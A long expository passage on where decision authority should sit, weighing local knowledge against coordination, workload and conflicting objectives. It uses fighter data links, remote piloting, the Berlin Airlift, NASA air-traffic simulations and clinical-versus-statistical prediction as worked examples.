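For Jensen and Meckling, then, the designer's choice is between moving knowledge and moving decision rights, and moving decision rights has a cost as well. Employees have aims of their own, so a company that delegates has to spend money on supervision and incentives, and still gets some decisions that suit the employee better than the company. These are the costs of inconsistent objectives. Jensen and Meckling drew them as a curve that rises ever more steeply as a decision moves down from the chief executive. The costs of poor information fall at first and are lowest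 where the specific knowledge is. Their diagram has no numbers, but invented ones show how it works:

| Levels below the chief executive | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of poor information | 20 | 11 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Cost of inconsistent objectives | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 8 | 9 | 16 |

The best-informed employee is three levels down, but the total is lowest at level two. With smooth curves, the best place for the decision is always somewhat nearer to headquarters than the knowledge, because a small move up from the point where information costs are lowest barely worsens the information but noticeably reduces the conflict of aims. The 1951 rule uses only the first row, so it gives the right answer when the second row is zero, as it would be for a pilot and a controller who want exactly the same thing.

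Specific knowledge can be found at any level of an organisation. Jensen and Meckling give the example of a machine operator who knows the quirks of one machine, and a chief financial officer who knows how the company should raise money. Better communication can therefore move decisions up or down. Mrs. Fields' Cookies used computers to collect detailed, timely information from its shops, and headquarters then directed them almost hour by hour. The department-store chain J.C. Penney used satellite television to show goods to its local managers. This made its central buyers' knowledge easier to send, so the local managers could choose their own stock.

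### Fighters with and without a data link

In the mid-1990s, at the request of Congress, the US Air Force tested the effect of a better communications link. It compared F-15 fighters that had only voice radio with F-15s that also had Link 16, a data link that shows the positions of other aircraft on a cockpit screen. The test covered more than 12,000 training sorties, by day and by night, from two fighters against two up to eight against sixteen. An AWACS, a large aircraft with a long-range radar, guided the fighters in every case, and the opposing side's capabilities stayed the same. Daniel Gonzales and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, analysed the results in *Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005).

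| | Voice only | Voice and Link 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft positions the channel can carry | About 3 in ten seconds | Up to 128 a second |
| Opponents "shot down" per own loss, by day | 3.10 | 8.11 |
| Opponents "shot down" per own loss, by night | 3.62 | 9.40 |

The ratio rose about 2.6 times in both conditions. On the voice channel only one person could speak at a time, and each pilot had to work out where everyone was from a stream of spoken reports. Experienced pilots told the RAND team this was slow and mentally taxing. The reports also went out of date quickly. A fighter flying at 250 metres a second covers 2.5 kilometres in ten seconds, and the RAND team treated any position more than ten seconds old as worthless.

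To trace the effect of the link, they modelled the opening of a four-against-four air fight in which two of the enemy fighters were visible only to the AWACS. They scored each pilot's information from 0 to 1, giving full marks to a position less than a second old and a quarter of the marks to one between one and ten seconds old. The aircraft's own sensors gave an average score of 0.28 with or without the link. Information from the network raised the average to 0.40 with voice and 0.91 with Link 16.

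The pilots said that with the better picture they spent less time working out where everyone was and had more time to choose a course of action. They could turn towards an opponent before their own radar had detected it, and the wingman, who would otherwise mostly keep watch and protect the leader, could attack as well. These explanations come from formal interviews with two pilots and discussions with four others. The team had no measurements of the pilots' awareness or decision-making during the fights, and the scores depend on weights that the analysts chose. The improvement in the kill ratio is therefore much better established than the explanation for it.

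In this case information moved to the decider, and it worked very well. The AWACS was the source of some of the most important facts, so a designer who followed the second half of the 1951 rule literally might have given its controllers more of the decisions. Link 16 made that unnecessary by sending those facts to the pilots, who also had their own sensors and had to do the manoeuvring. The link also spread decisions more widely, as the satellite television did at J.C. Penney, since wingmen could now make choices they had previously left to the leader. But the test varied only the information. Nobody compared pilots who had the link with AWACS controllers who had the same picture and the authority to direct every turn, so the results do not show which of the two should decide once both are well informed.

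### Pilots and commanders at a distance

Remote piloting takes the opposite approach to the 1951 rule by moving the pilot out of the cockpit and sending the view from the aircraft to wherever the pilot sits. A crew in Nevada can fly an American Reaper over another continent by satellite. A satellite in geostationary orbit is about 36,000 kilometres up, so a picture travels at least 72,000 kilometres to reach the pilot, and the pilot's command travels as far back. At the speed of light the round trip takes about half a second. Signal processing and the pilot's reaction time add to this delay.

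Nearness to the source is better measured in time than in kilometres, and judged against how fast the situation changes. A half-second delay makes no difference to a decision about which valley to search next, but an aircraft flying at 60 metres a second just above a runway covers 30 metres before a correction can arrive. For years the Air Force therefore kept a separate crew near the airfield, with a direct radio link, to handle takeoff and landing, while the distant crew flew the aircraft in between. Reapers have since gained automatic landing, so the onboard system now makes the fastest corrections.

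Once the crew has video, it is easy to send a copy to headquarters, where a general can watch a single vehicle on a distant road and may feel as well informed as the people flying the aircraft. Sometimes the general is better informed, as when only headquarters knows that friendly troops are in the next building. But the video leaves out much of what the crew has learned from hours of watching the same road, which is specific knowledge in Jensen and Meckling's sense. A general who is timing one attack is also not attending to the decisions that only a general knows enough to make.

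The Air Force has acknowledged a drift of this kind. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Decentralize and Conquer* quotes an official publication which says that, although doctrine had favoured decentralised execution, conditions in the last few decades had "typified centralization at all levels". It does not attribute this to video links alone. Still, it is evidence that an organisation can spend a long time doing the opposite of its written principle about who decides.

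In 2021 the principle itself changed from "centralized control, decentralized execution", which had stood for more than 45 years, to "centralized command, distributed control, and decentralized execution". According to the Mitchell Institute's *Applying Centralized Command, Distributed Control, and Decentralized Execution to Modern Air Operations* (2023), the main purpose of adding "distributed control" was to separate the authority of command from the function of control. Roughly, a senior commander still sets the aims and priorities, while several subordinate headquarters can direct the forces from day to day, and the crews choose how to carry out their missions. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force rewrites basic doctrine, focuses on mission command, airpower evolution*, General Charles Brown, then the head of the service, told leaders to "push decisions to the lowest competent, capable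 level". Brown's condition is competence rather than information, as in the 1951 rule, and the difference matters because the lowest level that has the facts may not be able to use them.

### When the link fails

The new doctrine is partly a response to the risk that an enemy will jam or destroy communications. If that happens, an arrangement that relies on sending information to a distant decider leaves nobody able to decide. The U.S. Air Force's *Mission Command* therefore calls for airmen to be able to carry out missions when isolated from higher-level decision makers, guided by what they know of the commander's intent. The Mitchell Institute's *Distributed Judgment* (2026) argues for sharing information as closely as possible across a force while delegating decision authority in advance to those at the point of action. It cites the Battle of Britain and the 1944 invasion of Normandy as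 examples of this combination, and concludes that current practice still falls short of the doctrine. Such historical cases can show that an arrangement is workable, but not how much it contributed to a victory.

The benefit of delegating in advance is easy to calculate in the landing example. Suppose that an aircraft without a crew has an onboard computer that judges the runway correctly 90 per cent of the time, so that its decisions are worth 5.2. A distant pilot, who can also consult other sources, is right 95 per cent of the time, for a value of 6.6. An enemy jams the link on a proportion p of flights. There are three possible arrangements:

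| Arrangement | Expected value | No jamming | Link jammed on half of flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot decides, and the aircraft diverts if the link fails | 6.6(1 − p) | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| The computer always decides | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| The pilot decides, and the computer takes over if the link fails | 6.6(1 − p) + 5.2p | 6.6 | 5.9 |

If the designer has to choose one decider for every flight, the better-informed pilot is the right choice only while jamming affects fewer than about 21 per cent of flights. Above that, the less well-informed computer does better because it is on board. Delegating to the computer only when the link fails is at least as good as either choice at every level of jamming. However, the aircraft must be able to detect that it has lost the link and reject false commands from an enemy imitating the pilot. The computer's judgement must also be accurate enough to act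 on; otherwise, the aircraft should divert whenever it loses contact.

Jamming often cuts the radio link to small drones in the war in Ukraine, so designers have tried both keeping the operator connected and moving decisions on board. Some drones trail a thin optical fibre that a radio jammer cannot affect, so the operator keeps receiving the picture and stays in control to the end. Others carry a computer that can steer the last stretch towards a target the operator has already selected. This design moves only the steering corrections on board, because they cannot wait for the link to come back.

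## Pilots or controllers: local knowledge and decisions that must fit together

Deciding near the source of information avoids the delays and errors of a long chain of messages. This works well when a decision doesn't depend on others, as when a pilot leaves an icy cloud with no other aircraft nearby. But in busy airspace, the best action for one aircraft often depends on what another is about to do, and a pilot may not know that even if he knows everything about his own aircraft.

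Fitts and colleagues explained the problem six pages before they stated the 1951 rule. Many people want to fly to the same place at about the same time, and they all have to land on the same runway. Aircraft moving independently would be likely to collide, so a control system has to make each aircraft's movements depend on those of the others. The 1951 rule leaves the coordination of traffic to controllers, but on the grounds that they are better informed about traffic. A small example can show that having more facts and making decisions fit together are different advantages.

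### Two aircraft and one runway slot

Suppose aircraft A and B are approaching an airport that has one landing slot free in the next few minutes. Each pilot has private information, because he knows whether his own aircraft is low on fuel and the other pilot does not. Each aircraft has an even chance of being low on fuel, independently of the other.

The slot is worth 10 if an aircraft with low fuel uses it, 4 if an aircraft with plenty of fuel uses it, and 0 if nobody does. If both try to use it, both have to break off at the last moment, at a loss of 20. A natural plan is for each pilot to go first if his fuel is low and to wait otherwise:

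| | B's fuel is low | B has plenty |
|---|---|---|
| A's fuel is low | Both go: −20 | A lands: 10 |
| A has plenty | B lands: 10 | Both wait: 0 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the pilots clash a quarter of the time, both wait a quarter of the time, and the average payoff is 0. Both pilots use accurate information, at its source and without delay, but on average they do no better than if neither landed.

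The pilots would do better to ignore their fuel gauges. If A always goes first, the slot goes to an aircraft with low fuel half the time, and the average is 7. No plan without messages can beat this, even if a clash carries no penalty. So a pilot's knowledge of his own fuel doesn't help with this decision unless somebody else has it too.

Both problems are solved if each pilot tells a controller whether fuel is low, which takes one bit. If only one aircraft is low on fuel, the controller gives it the slot. Otherwise A gets it. Exactly one aircraft lands every time, and three times in four that aircraft is low on fuel, so the average rises to 8.5.

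The pilots can get the same result without a controller if they have already agreed who goes in each case. A tells B whether he is low on fuel. If he is, A goes, and if not, B goes. This takes only one message and is also worth 8.5. The pilots lacked a message and a rule for using it, and they can have both without a superior.

The controller does have an advantage when messages go wrong. Suppose that one message in ten says the opposite of the truth, but that both pilots always hear the controller's instruction correctly:

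| Arrangement | All messages correct | One message in ten wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Each pilot goes if his own fuel is low | 0 | 0 |
| A always goes first | 7 | 7 |
| A tells B, who goes only if A has plenty | 8.5 | 6.65 |
| Both tell a controller, who names one aircraft | 8.5 | 8.2 |

A wrong report can make the controller choose the wrong aircraft, but he will still choose only one. When the pilots decide between themselves, a wrong report can send both aircraft to the runway, or neither. With errors this common, the pilots would do better to follow a fixed order without exchanging reports.

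### What a team needs to share

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner worked out the general theory of such problems in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). The members of a team share one goal but know different things and control different actions. Solving a team problem means finding the best set of rules, one for each member, for choosing an action based on what that member knows, rather than finding the best-informed member.

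If a set of rules is the best possible, no member can improve the result by changing only his or her own rule, but this can also be true of a poor set. Suppose that A is low on fuel nine times in ten and B only one time in ten. The average payoff is 4.6 if B always goes first and 9.4 if A does. Neither pilot can correct this alone. If A starts going when his fuel is low, he clashes with B, and if B starts waiting, the slot goes unused. Someone has to change both rules at once. Even a system in which pilots make every decision in the air therefore needs someone to set the order of priority beforehand.

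The theory also shows how local information loses value as the need for decisions to fit together grows. In a simple example, two aircraft fly one behind the other along a corridor. Each aircraft's most economical speed is equally likely to be one unit above or below a standard speed, and only its own crew knows which. The penalty is the sum of the squares of each aircraft's departure from its own best speed, plus w times the square of the difference between the two speeds, where the weight w reflects how much it matters that the aircraft keep together.

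If the crews cannot communicate, each can move some fraction b of the way from the standard speed towards its own best speed. The two departures then cost 2(1 − b)² in total. The speeds differ by 2b half the time and not at all otherwise, which adds 2wb² on average. The total is lowest when b = 1/(1 + w), so crews should respond less to their own situation as w rises. If both simply flew at the standard speed, the cost would be 2. Compared with that, the gains are:

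| Weight on keeping together (w) | Each crew uses its own information | Someone who knows both facts sets both speeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 1.02 |

When w is 0, the decisions are separable and there is no reason to send the information anywhere. When w is 20, a crew gains almost nothing by acting on its own knowledge alone, but that knowledge keeps about half its value when combined with the other crew's. Most of that value comes from the times when both crews prefer the same speed and can fly it, which a crew cannot recognize on its own. The difference between the two columns is also the largest loss from delay and error that a designer should accept to combine the crews' knowledge.

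Marschak and Radner's teams have one shared goal. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008), by Ricardo Alonso, Wouter Dessein and Niko Matouschek, drops this assumption and uses costs of much the same form. In the model, two managers each know the local conditions of their own division and care more about that division than about the other. They can send reports, which nobody can check, either to headquarters, which then makes both decisions, or to each other and then decide for themselves.

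Alonso and his co-authors conclude that local decisions can be better than central ones even when coordination is extremely important, provided that the managers' aims are close enough. Central decisions are better when coordination matters and the aims are further apart. In their model, as coordination becomes more important, headquarters compromises more between the divisions, so each manager has more reason to exaggerate to shift the compromise in his favor. Reports to headquarters therefore become less informative, while reports between the managers become more informative because each has more to gain from letting the other know what to expect.

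Pilots and controllers have very similar aims, so the need to coordinate does not by itself show that controllers should decide. In the slot example, the argument for the controller depended on errors in the messages, and it would also depend on how many aircraft had to exchange them.

### Spacing on the Berlin Airlift

In the Berlin Airlift, which began in June 1948 after Soviet forces closed the land routes to the western part of the city, American and British aircraft carried in food and coal along narrow air corridors. Fitts and his colleague Long observed the operation that year and interviewed many of the pilots, controllers and operations staff. Fitts and colleagues later reported that aircraft took off three or four minutes apart, but the pilots could not hold that spacing along the corridors. Nearly everyone involved agreed that this was the main limit on traffic, rather than the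 radar that guided aircraft in to land.

A small difference in speed is enough to cause this. If one aircraft flies 5 per cent faster than the one ahead, it gains about two minutes in forty, so a gap of three minutes shrinks to one. Each pilot knew his own airspeed and engine settings better than anyone on the ground. But spacing depends on both aircraft, and in cloud neither pilot could see the gap between them. Crews on the southern route announced when they passed the radio beacon at Fulda so the pilot behind could check the gap, but it could change again over the rest of the flight.

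The airlift's commander, General William Tunner, also took one choice away from the pilots after 13 August 1948, when aircraft waiting to land piled up over Berlin in bad weather. From then on, a pilot who missed his approach had to fly back to base with his cargo. Some of these pilots must have been right to think they could land at a second attempt. But an aircraft that turned back to try again would have been in the way of those arriving behind it every few minutes, and its pilot was badly placed to judge how that would affect them.

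The evidence on spacing comes from observation and interviews, and Fitts and colleagues gave no figures for how far the gaps drifted. They concluded that exact take-off times could not guarantee an orderly stream of arrivals one or two minutes apart. They found it highly encouraging that controllers on the airlift and in Chicago had used radar to give pilots headings to fly.

Under central control in 1950, controllers usually moved waiting aircraft down one at a time through layers of airspace, and delays occasionally reached several hours. Fitts and colleagues therefore wanted the least control that would handle traffic safely and efficiently. They thought accurate navigation by the individual pilot might be enough over much of a route, but that control would be essential within 30 to 50 miles of an airport. In terms of the speed example, w is small in open airspace and grows as aircraft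 converge on a runway, so who should decide can change during a flight even if nobody learns anything new.

### Ground-controlled interception

British air defence had a procedure for making such a change during the Battle of Britain in 1940. Controllers on the ground directed fighters towards German formations by radio. Their map, on which staff plotted reports from coastal radar and observers, covered far more sky than any pilot could see. The controllers also chose which squadrons to send and which to hold back for a later raid. When the leader of a fighter formation saw the enemy, he called "Tally-ho" and directed the attack from then on.

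The 1951 rule fits both halves of this procedure. Radar could show a raid long before the fighters saw it, but it measured height and numbers poorly, and the plots were out of date by the time they reached the map. Once the leader saw the enemy, he had better and newer information about everything that mattered to the attack. His decisions had to fit mainly with those of the pilots beside him, who could see him. The choice of squadrons, which had to fit with everything else in the sky, stayed on the ground.

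Night interceptions had an extra step. From 1941, a controller at a ground-controlled interception station could follow both the fighter and the bomber on one radar screen. He guided the fighter until its own short-range radar detected the bomber. The radar operator on board then directed the pilot until the pilot could see the bomber. Authority moved each time a source nearer to the target became good enough to use, and each transfer was announced to everyone with a spoken word.

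This record shows that air forces found the practice workable but doesn't compare it with an alternative. The practice also depended on correct sightings, since a leader who had seen the wrong aircraft would take over with worse information than the controller had.

### Simulating aircraft that choose their own slots

The 1951 report had found very little research on dividing responsibility, and researchers at Fitts's university soon took up the question. In *Air traffic control system effectiveness*, a study for the US Air Force, Kidd and Kinkade (1958) examined the division of responsibility between pilots and ground controllers. *A summary of research methods, operator characteristics, and system design specifications* (Kidd, 1959) drew on work with the university's simulated radar control system.

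A much later NASA simulation comes closest to the runway-slot example. In *Separation Assurance and Scheduling Coordination in the Arrival Environment*, Aweiss, Cone and colleagues used the flight plans of 1,942 arrivals at Dallas/Fort Worth on three days in 2012. No people took part. The same software detected conflicts and calculated new routes in every run, and the researchers changed only where it ran. In the ground version, it had every aircraft's plans at once. In the airborne version, each aircraft ran its own copy, which could detect other aircraft only within 100 nautical miles and received their new plans up to 30 seconds late.

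Aircraft had to pass the entry point to the airport's airspace at least 72 seconds apart. The researchers also varied who made the timetable. It could be the same system that chose the routes, or a separate scheduler on the ground that gave every aircraft a time:

| Who makes the timetable | Total delay when aircraft choose their own routes | Total delay when the ground chooses them |
|---|---|---|
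| The system that chooses the routes | 597 minutes | 526 minutes |
| A separate scheduler on the ground | 559 minutes | 521 minutes |

Aircraft that scheduled themselves sometimes chose the same slot, and one then had to change its plan after starting to follow it. These late changes affected 3.8 per cent of arrivals. In about half of these cases the other aircraft had been out of range, and in the rest the two had planned at the same moment. Their original plans had included less delay than the ground system would have assigned, because they had picked short routes without information about another aircraft about to get in the way.

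With the separate scheduler, late changes fell to 2.8 per cent. The timetable gave each aircraft information about others beyond its range, and conflicts caused by not knowing about them fell from 2.0 to 0.9 per cent of arrivals. It did not reduce conflicts between aircraft that chose their routes at the same time. This small central summary cut the extra delay by almost half, from 71 minutes to 38, while the aircraft still chose their own routes.

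The 71 minutes average only about two seconds per arrival, and no two aircraft came too close in any version of the simulation. Aweiss and colleagues assumed perfect predictions, shared without errors, and left out the weather. To break ties, they gave an aircraft with a scheduled time priority over one without, and otherwise used a simulated coin toss whose result both aircraft knew. The disadvantage of local decisions would presumably grow with heavier traffic or less reliable messages, but the study tested neither.

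### Tests with pilots and controllers

Experiments with people have to account for skill, attention and trust in equipment as well as information. In an early experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Imrich (1971), in *Concept Development and Evaluation of Airborne Traffic Displays*, gave pilots in a simulated airliner cockpit a screen showing the surrounding traffic, which only controllers could otherwise see. In the proposed system, ground computers would broadcast the radar picture, with a full update every four seconds. When pilots with this display took a limited part in controlling the traffic, they kept more accurate spacing and needed fewer radio messages, and their workload remained satisfactory. Imrich intended the display for a system that controllers on the ground would still manage, and called the evaluation preliminary.

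NASA made a more ambitious comparison in 2010, reported by Wing, Prevot and colleagues in *Comparison of Ground-Based and Airborne Function Allocation Concepts for NextGen*. They ran two experiments that started with the same traffic in the same airspace, above 29,000 feet over the American Midwest. They set normal peak traffic there at 164 aircraft and tested 1.5 and 2 times that density. Aircraft had to stay 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and a conflict meant that two aircraft were predicted to come closer than this.

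In the ground-based experiment, ten controllers supervised software that detected conflicts and sent new routes straight to the aircraft. They handled the conflicts that the software could not resolve within set limits. In the airborne experiment, software on each aircraft detected conflicts and offered solutions, and the pilot chose one. Forty-eight airline pilots took part, twelve at a time, and the researchers analysed the results of 46. Right-of-way rules required one aircraft in each conflict to move. The software alerted the other crew later, and only if the conflict remained. This arrangement is a version of the agreed order in the slot example.

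These are the main results from the 30-minute runs, for comparable aircraft:

| Measure | Ground-based | Airborne |
|---|---|---|
| Average extra distance at 1.5 times normal traffic, without set arrival times | 2.2 nautical miles | 0.8 nautical miles |
| The same at twice normal traffic | 5.0 nautical miles | 3.3 nautical miles |
| Lateness that 95 per cent of scheduled aircraft did not exceed | 21 seconds | 9 seconds |
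| Average time in hand when a conflict was resolved | 6.3 to 8.2 minutes | 5.7 to 6.3 minutes |
| Cases of aircraft coming too close | 0 | 6 |

The last row is not strong evidence in favor of the controllers. Over a wider area than that row covers, aircraft flown by the pilots came too close to others ten times, and faults in the simulation or its software contributed to nine of these cases. Some simulated aircraft, for instance, broadcast the wrong target altitude. Aircraft handled by the controllers also came too close to others, among traffic outside the comparison. Wing and colleagues concluded that the numbers from the two experiments cannot be compared.

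The controllers had difficulty at twice normal traffic, when a dense stream of departures from St Louis climbed into other busy streams and the software often detected conflicts with less than four minutes left. A controller would try to stop an aircraft's climb while a separate emergency program, which he could not switch off, sent the same aircraft a new heading. He then had to check whether the altitude he had just given was still safe. The controller and the program were both on the ground and had the same position reports broadcast by the aircraft, but their decisions still did not fit together. Putting decisions in one place is therefore not enough to coordinate them if more than one party there can act alone.

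Shorter runs of 15 minutes tested what happens when many plans have to change. The researchers told 75 aircraft to arrive four to six minutes later than planned, either all at once or one every ten seconds. At the end of the runs, the aircraft in the ground-based experiment were on course to arrive about 100 to 120 seconds too early on average, compared with a little over 20 seconds in the airborne one. Crews can work on all 75 changes at the same time, whereas a controller has to take them in turn. But most of the difference arose because the runs were short. Controllers dealt with the nearest aircraft first, and nearly all the flights they had not reached still had more than 25 minutes to go. Whether the changes came together or one by one made no significant difference in either experiment.

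Wing and colleagues found no substantial difference in performance where they could compare the two arrangements, and they did not intend the results as advice on which to choose. The experiments changed both where decisions were made and how automated they were, because only the ground software could act without a person. The two laboratories also used different simulators. In an airborne run, only twelve of the several hundred aircraft had a human pilot, who flew without a co-pilot. The wind forecast had no errors, and every aircraft in a run followed the same system, so the experiments did not test a mixture of the two.

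*Design and Evaluation of NextGen Aircraft Separation Assurance Concepts* (2012), a third study, by Ho, Johnson and colleagues, compared three arrangements in one simulator, at three times normal traffic. Each arrangement made a different party (pilots, controllers or software) responsible for resolving 75 per cent of the conflicts while the aircraft cruised past storms. Controllers resolved the other 25 per cent, unless they already had the larger share, in which case software did. The aircraft then descended towards Louisville, Kentucky, with each pilot using a spacing tool to stay 105 seconds behind an assigned leader.

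When pilots had been mainly responsible for resolving conflicts, more aircraft per hour reached the final approach, close to the planned rate of 34.3, and the average spacing was nearer to 105 seconds than when software had been in charge. Aircraft broke speed limits on the descent 55 times after pilots had resolved most conflicts, 77 times after controllers had, and 60 times after software had. Pilots were most aware of the situation when they had the main responsibility and least aware when software did.

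These results favour giving pilots responsibility, but they do not show that pilots are better at keeping aircraft apart, because all the spacing and speed measurements came from the descent, when controllers had taken over separation in every arrangement. Ho and colleagues suggest that pilots who had been resolving conflicts stayed more closely involved afterwards. This is plausible, and would mean that an earlier division of work affects how well people do a later task. However, pilots in the software-led arrangement had also lacked the tools for detecting and resolving conflicts, which might also explain the results. Equipment failures spoiled the first of the two weeks, leaving data from eight pilots and two controllers.

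The spacing task shows how a decision can be divided. Someone with a view of the whole stream chooses the order and the gap, and each pilot decides how to keep that gap. Pilots on the Berlin Airlift had a similar instruction, with a gap almost twice as long, but no continuous view of the aircraft ahead. Better information made it possible to delegate the task to pilots while keeping the common plan.

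### Free flight and self-separation today

Free flight was a bold plan to move decisions into the cockpit. In 1995, a task force of RTCA, an organisation that advises the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), proposed that pilots and airlines should choose their own routes and speeds in flight. Controllers would restrict them only to keep aircraft apart, avoid overloading airports, keep aircraft out of closed airspace or otherwise ensure safety. Each aircraft would have a small protected zone around it and a larger alert zone, and its crew could manoeuvre freely until its alert zone touched another's. Crews would thus make their own decisions until those decisions had to be coordinated with others', at which point a controller would step in.

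The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) described an extreme version of free flight in which all responsibility for separation between aircraft could rest with the pilot, a traffic display and a collision avoidance system. It classed free flight as still at the research stage.

By 2026, airlines had gained much of the freedom to choose routes, but not the responsibility for keeping aircraft apart. Across much of Europe's upper airspace, they can plan direct routes between entry and exit points instead of following fixed airways. Controllers in Europe and the United States still separate airliners that fly under instrument rules. Since 2020, American rules have required aircraft in most busy airspace to broadcast their position, which pilots would need to know to separate themselves. The rules do not require aircraft to carry a receiver and display, so controllers always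 get this information but pilots only sometimes do.

Pilots have taken over some limited tasks. On ocean routes, a crew with a suitable traffic display can check the distance to nearby aircraft before asking to climb or descend past them. American Airlines and the FAA have tested equipment that lets pilots keep a set interval behind another aircraft. The controller still approves each climb or descent and assigns the interval.

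In clear weather, controllers have long been able to let a pilot who reports another aircraft in sight take responsibility for keeping clear of it by eye, much as a wartime controller handed over at "Tally-ho". On 29 January 2025, the crew of an army helicopter near Reagan National Airport in Washington reported an airliner in sight and asked to do this. The controller agreed. The two aircraft collided, killing all 67 people on board. There were other causes, including a helicopter route that ran very close to a landing path. But the controller relied on the crew's report that they could see the right aircraft, and had no way to check what they were looking at.

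Small delivery drones have come closer to full self-separation. In 2024 the FAA allowed two companies to fly drones beyond their operators' sight in the same airspace near Dallas. The companies are responsible for keeping the drones apart, which they do by exchanging planned routes through shared software before takeoff. In August 2025 the FAA proposed national rules based on the same idea. No controller assigns the slots, but every operator has to share its plans and follow a common procedure when two plans conflict.

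## Workload and judgement: whether the informed party can use what it knows

Pilots who choose their own routes or keep their own spacing take on extra work along with the authority. They may then lack the time to use what they know, or use it badly. Fitts and colleagues followed their 1951 rule with a principle that deals with time: a system usually works best when the people in it share the work fairly. They did not explain what a designer should do when the two conflict, which happens whenever the best-informed person is also the busiest.

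### The pilot on an instrument approach

One example is a pilot landing by instruments in cloud, following a sloping path down to a runway he cannot see. He has to compare an instrument that shows how far he has strayed from the path with his compass heading, decide on a new heading and check the result, all while controlling the aircraft's speed and the angle of its nose and wings. Nobody is better informed about what the aircraft is doing, but he has little attention left for working out what to do next.

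Fitts and colleagues described two then-recent ways of lightening this load. In one, the ground-controlled approach, a radar operator at the airfield watched the aircraft's direction and height and periodically told the pilot which heading to fly and how fast to descend. The other was the Zero Reader, a computing instrument in the cockpit that continuously showed the pilot how much to bank or pitch the aircraft to stay on the path.

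The radar operator takes over a decision the pilot would otherwise make, while the Zero Reader does the pilot's arithmetic and leaves the decision to him. Both are compatible with deciding near the source, since the radar on the ground measures the aircraft's position and the cockpit instruments measure its movements. They differ more in heavy traffic. Talking a pilot down takes up a voice channel and most of an operator's attention, so the method relieves the pilot by giving work to someone who may soon be just as busy. Ten pilots can use Zero Readers at once, though this requires buying ten instruments. Military airfields still use ground-controlled approaches, and airliners carry flight directors descended from the Zero Reader.

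Both remedies also leave the pilot with less to read, which helps because he has to read a message before he can tell that it is irrelevant. The ideal decider in I. J. Good's theorem would gain nothing from this, since he can ignore any message without effort. Fitts and colleagues thought irrelevant information was at least as harmful as random noise, and possibly much worse, because people may take longer to recognise and discard it. They reported considerable evidence that too much information can overwhelm a person.

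Even relevant information can arrive faster than a person can use it. Suppose a pilot comes out of the cloud near the end of his approach and decides to land by eye. He can see nearly everything he needs, but he takes several seconds to judge his height, distance, rate of descent and drift. If he then finds he is well off the path, he may have no time to correct it. This was the ten psychologists' best guess about the human limit, and they gave no measurements.

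### How a queue wastes information

Overload can be costly even if the decider never makes a mistake. Suppose that a controller answers pilots' requests one at a time, in the order they arrive, and that each decision takes 30 seconds on average. The controller can therefore handle two requests a minute. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, requests arrive at random and decision times follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few long ones. The mean time from request to answer is then

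1/(μ − λ) minutes,

where μ is the number of requests the controller can handle per minute and λ is the number that arrive.

Now suppose that each request arrives with a fresh inspection report on the runway. The report is right 90 per cent of the time when new, and the runway is the fast-changing one from the earlier example, with a 5 per cent chance of change per minute. The report gets older while the pilot waits. The last column gives its average value if the controller knows its age and tells the pilot to divert once it is too old:

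| Requests per minute | Share of time the controller is busy | Mean time to an answer | Average value of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 minute | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 75% | 2 minutes | 3.9 |
| 1.8 | 90% | 5 minutes | 2.6 |
| 1.9 | 95% | 10 minutes | 1.7 |

The controller receives equally good reports in every row. But the pilot who sees the runway through haze can still gain 2.4 by acting at once. At 1.9 requests a minute, this pilot should decide without asking, even though the controller's report was the better one when it arrived.

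If a second controller takes half of the 1.8 requests a minute, the mean time to an answer falls from 5 minutes to about 55 seconds. Letting pilots make half the decisions themselves would shorten the controller's queue just as much. This is a good reason to share work fairly between people of similar ability. Waiting times rise steeply as workload nears capacity, so taking a task from an overloaded person saves much more time than a half-idle person spends doing it. However, two controllers have to coordinate their decisions, which takes up some of the time saved.

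The formula can overestimate how fast queues grow, because busy controllers can hurry, put off less urgent requests or skip a check. But some of these shortcuts lead to errors, which the model leaves out because it assumes that workload doesn't affect the quality of decisions.

### A better reading, badly used

Suppose that the pilot in the landing example has a reading of the runway that is right 90 per cent of the time but, through haste or confusion, does the opposite of what it indicates in one case out of five. The pilot then acts like a relay that reverses one message in five, which lowers the accuracy to 0.74, and the formula 28q − 20 gives a gain of only 0.72. A machine whose reading is right 80 per cent of the time, and which always uses it correctly, gains 2.4, so the machine should decide even though it is less informed.

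The pilot is the better choice only if misuse affects fewer than one case in eight. Giving the pilot a better reading would not help much. With perfect information and the same rate of misuse, the pilot would gain 2.4, the same as the machine gains with its poorer reading.

As with relays, errors that lead the pilot to divert do less harm. If all the lapses were of this kind, the gain would be 4.16, and the pilot should keep the decision. A designer should therefore not take a decision away from someone knowing only that they make mistakes in 20 per cent of cases.

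If the pilot can pass the 90 per cent reading to the machine, and the machine uses it without error, the gain is 5.2, which is better than either of the other arrangements. The party that observes a fact need not be the one that draws the conclusion, although the 1951 rule has one party do both. Psychologists had been collecting evidence on this division of labour since the 1920s.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

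In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of predicting what will happen to a person, such as whether a patient will recover or a prisoner will reoffend. In clinical prediction, a professional considers the facts and forms a judgement. In statistical prediction, also called mechanical or actuarial, somebody puts the facts into a fixed formula or table. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reviewed the debate that followed.

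Perhaps the earliest comparison of expert judgement with a simple count came from Illinois in 1928. For each of 3,000 parolees, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors were favourable, without weighting any of them. Three prison psychiatrists also gave their opinions. The psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizeable share of cases undecided.

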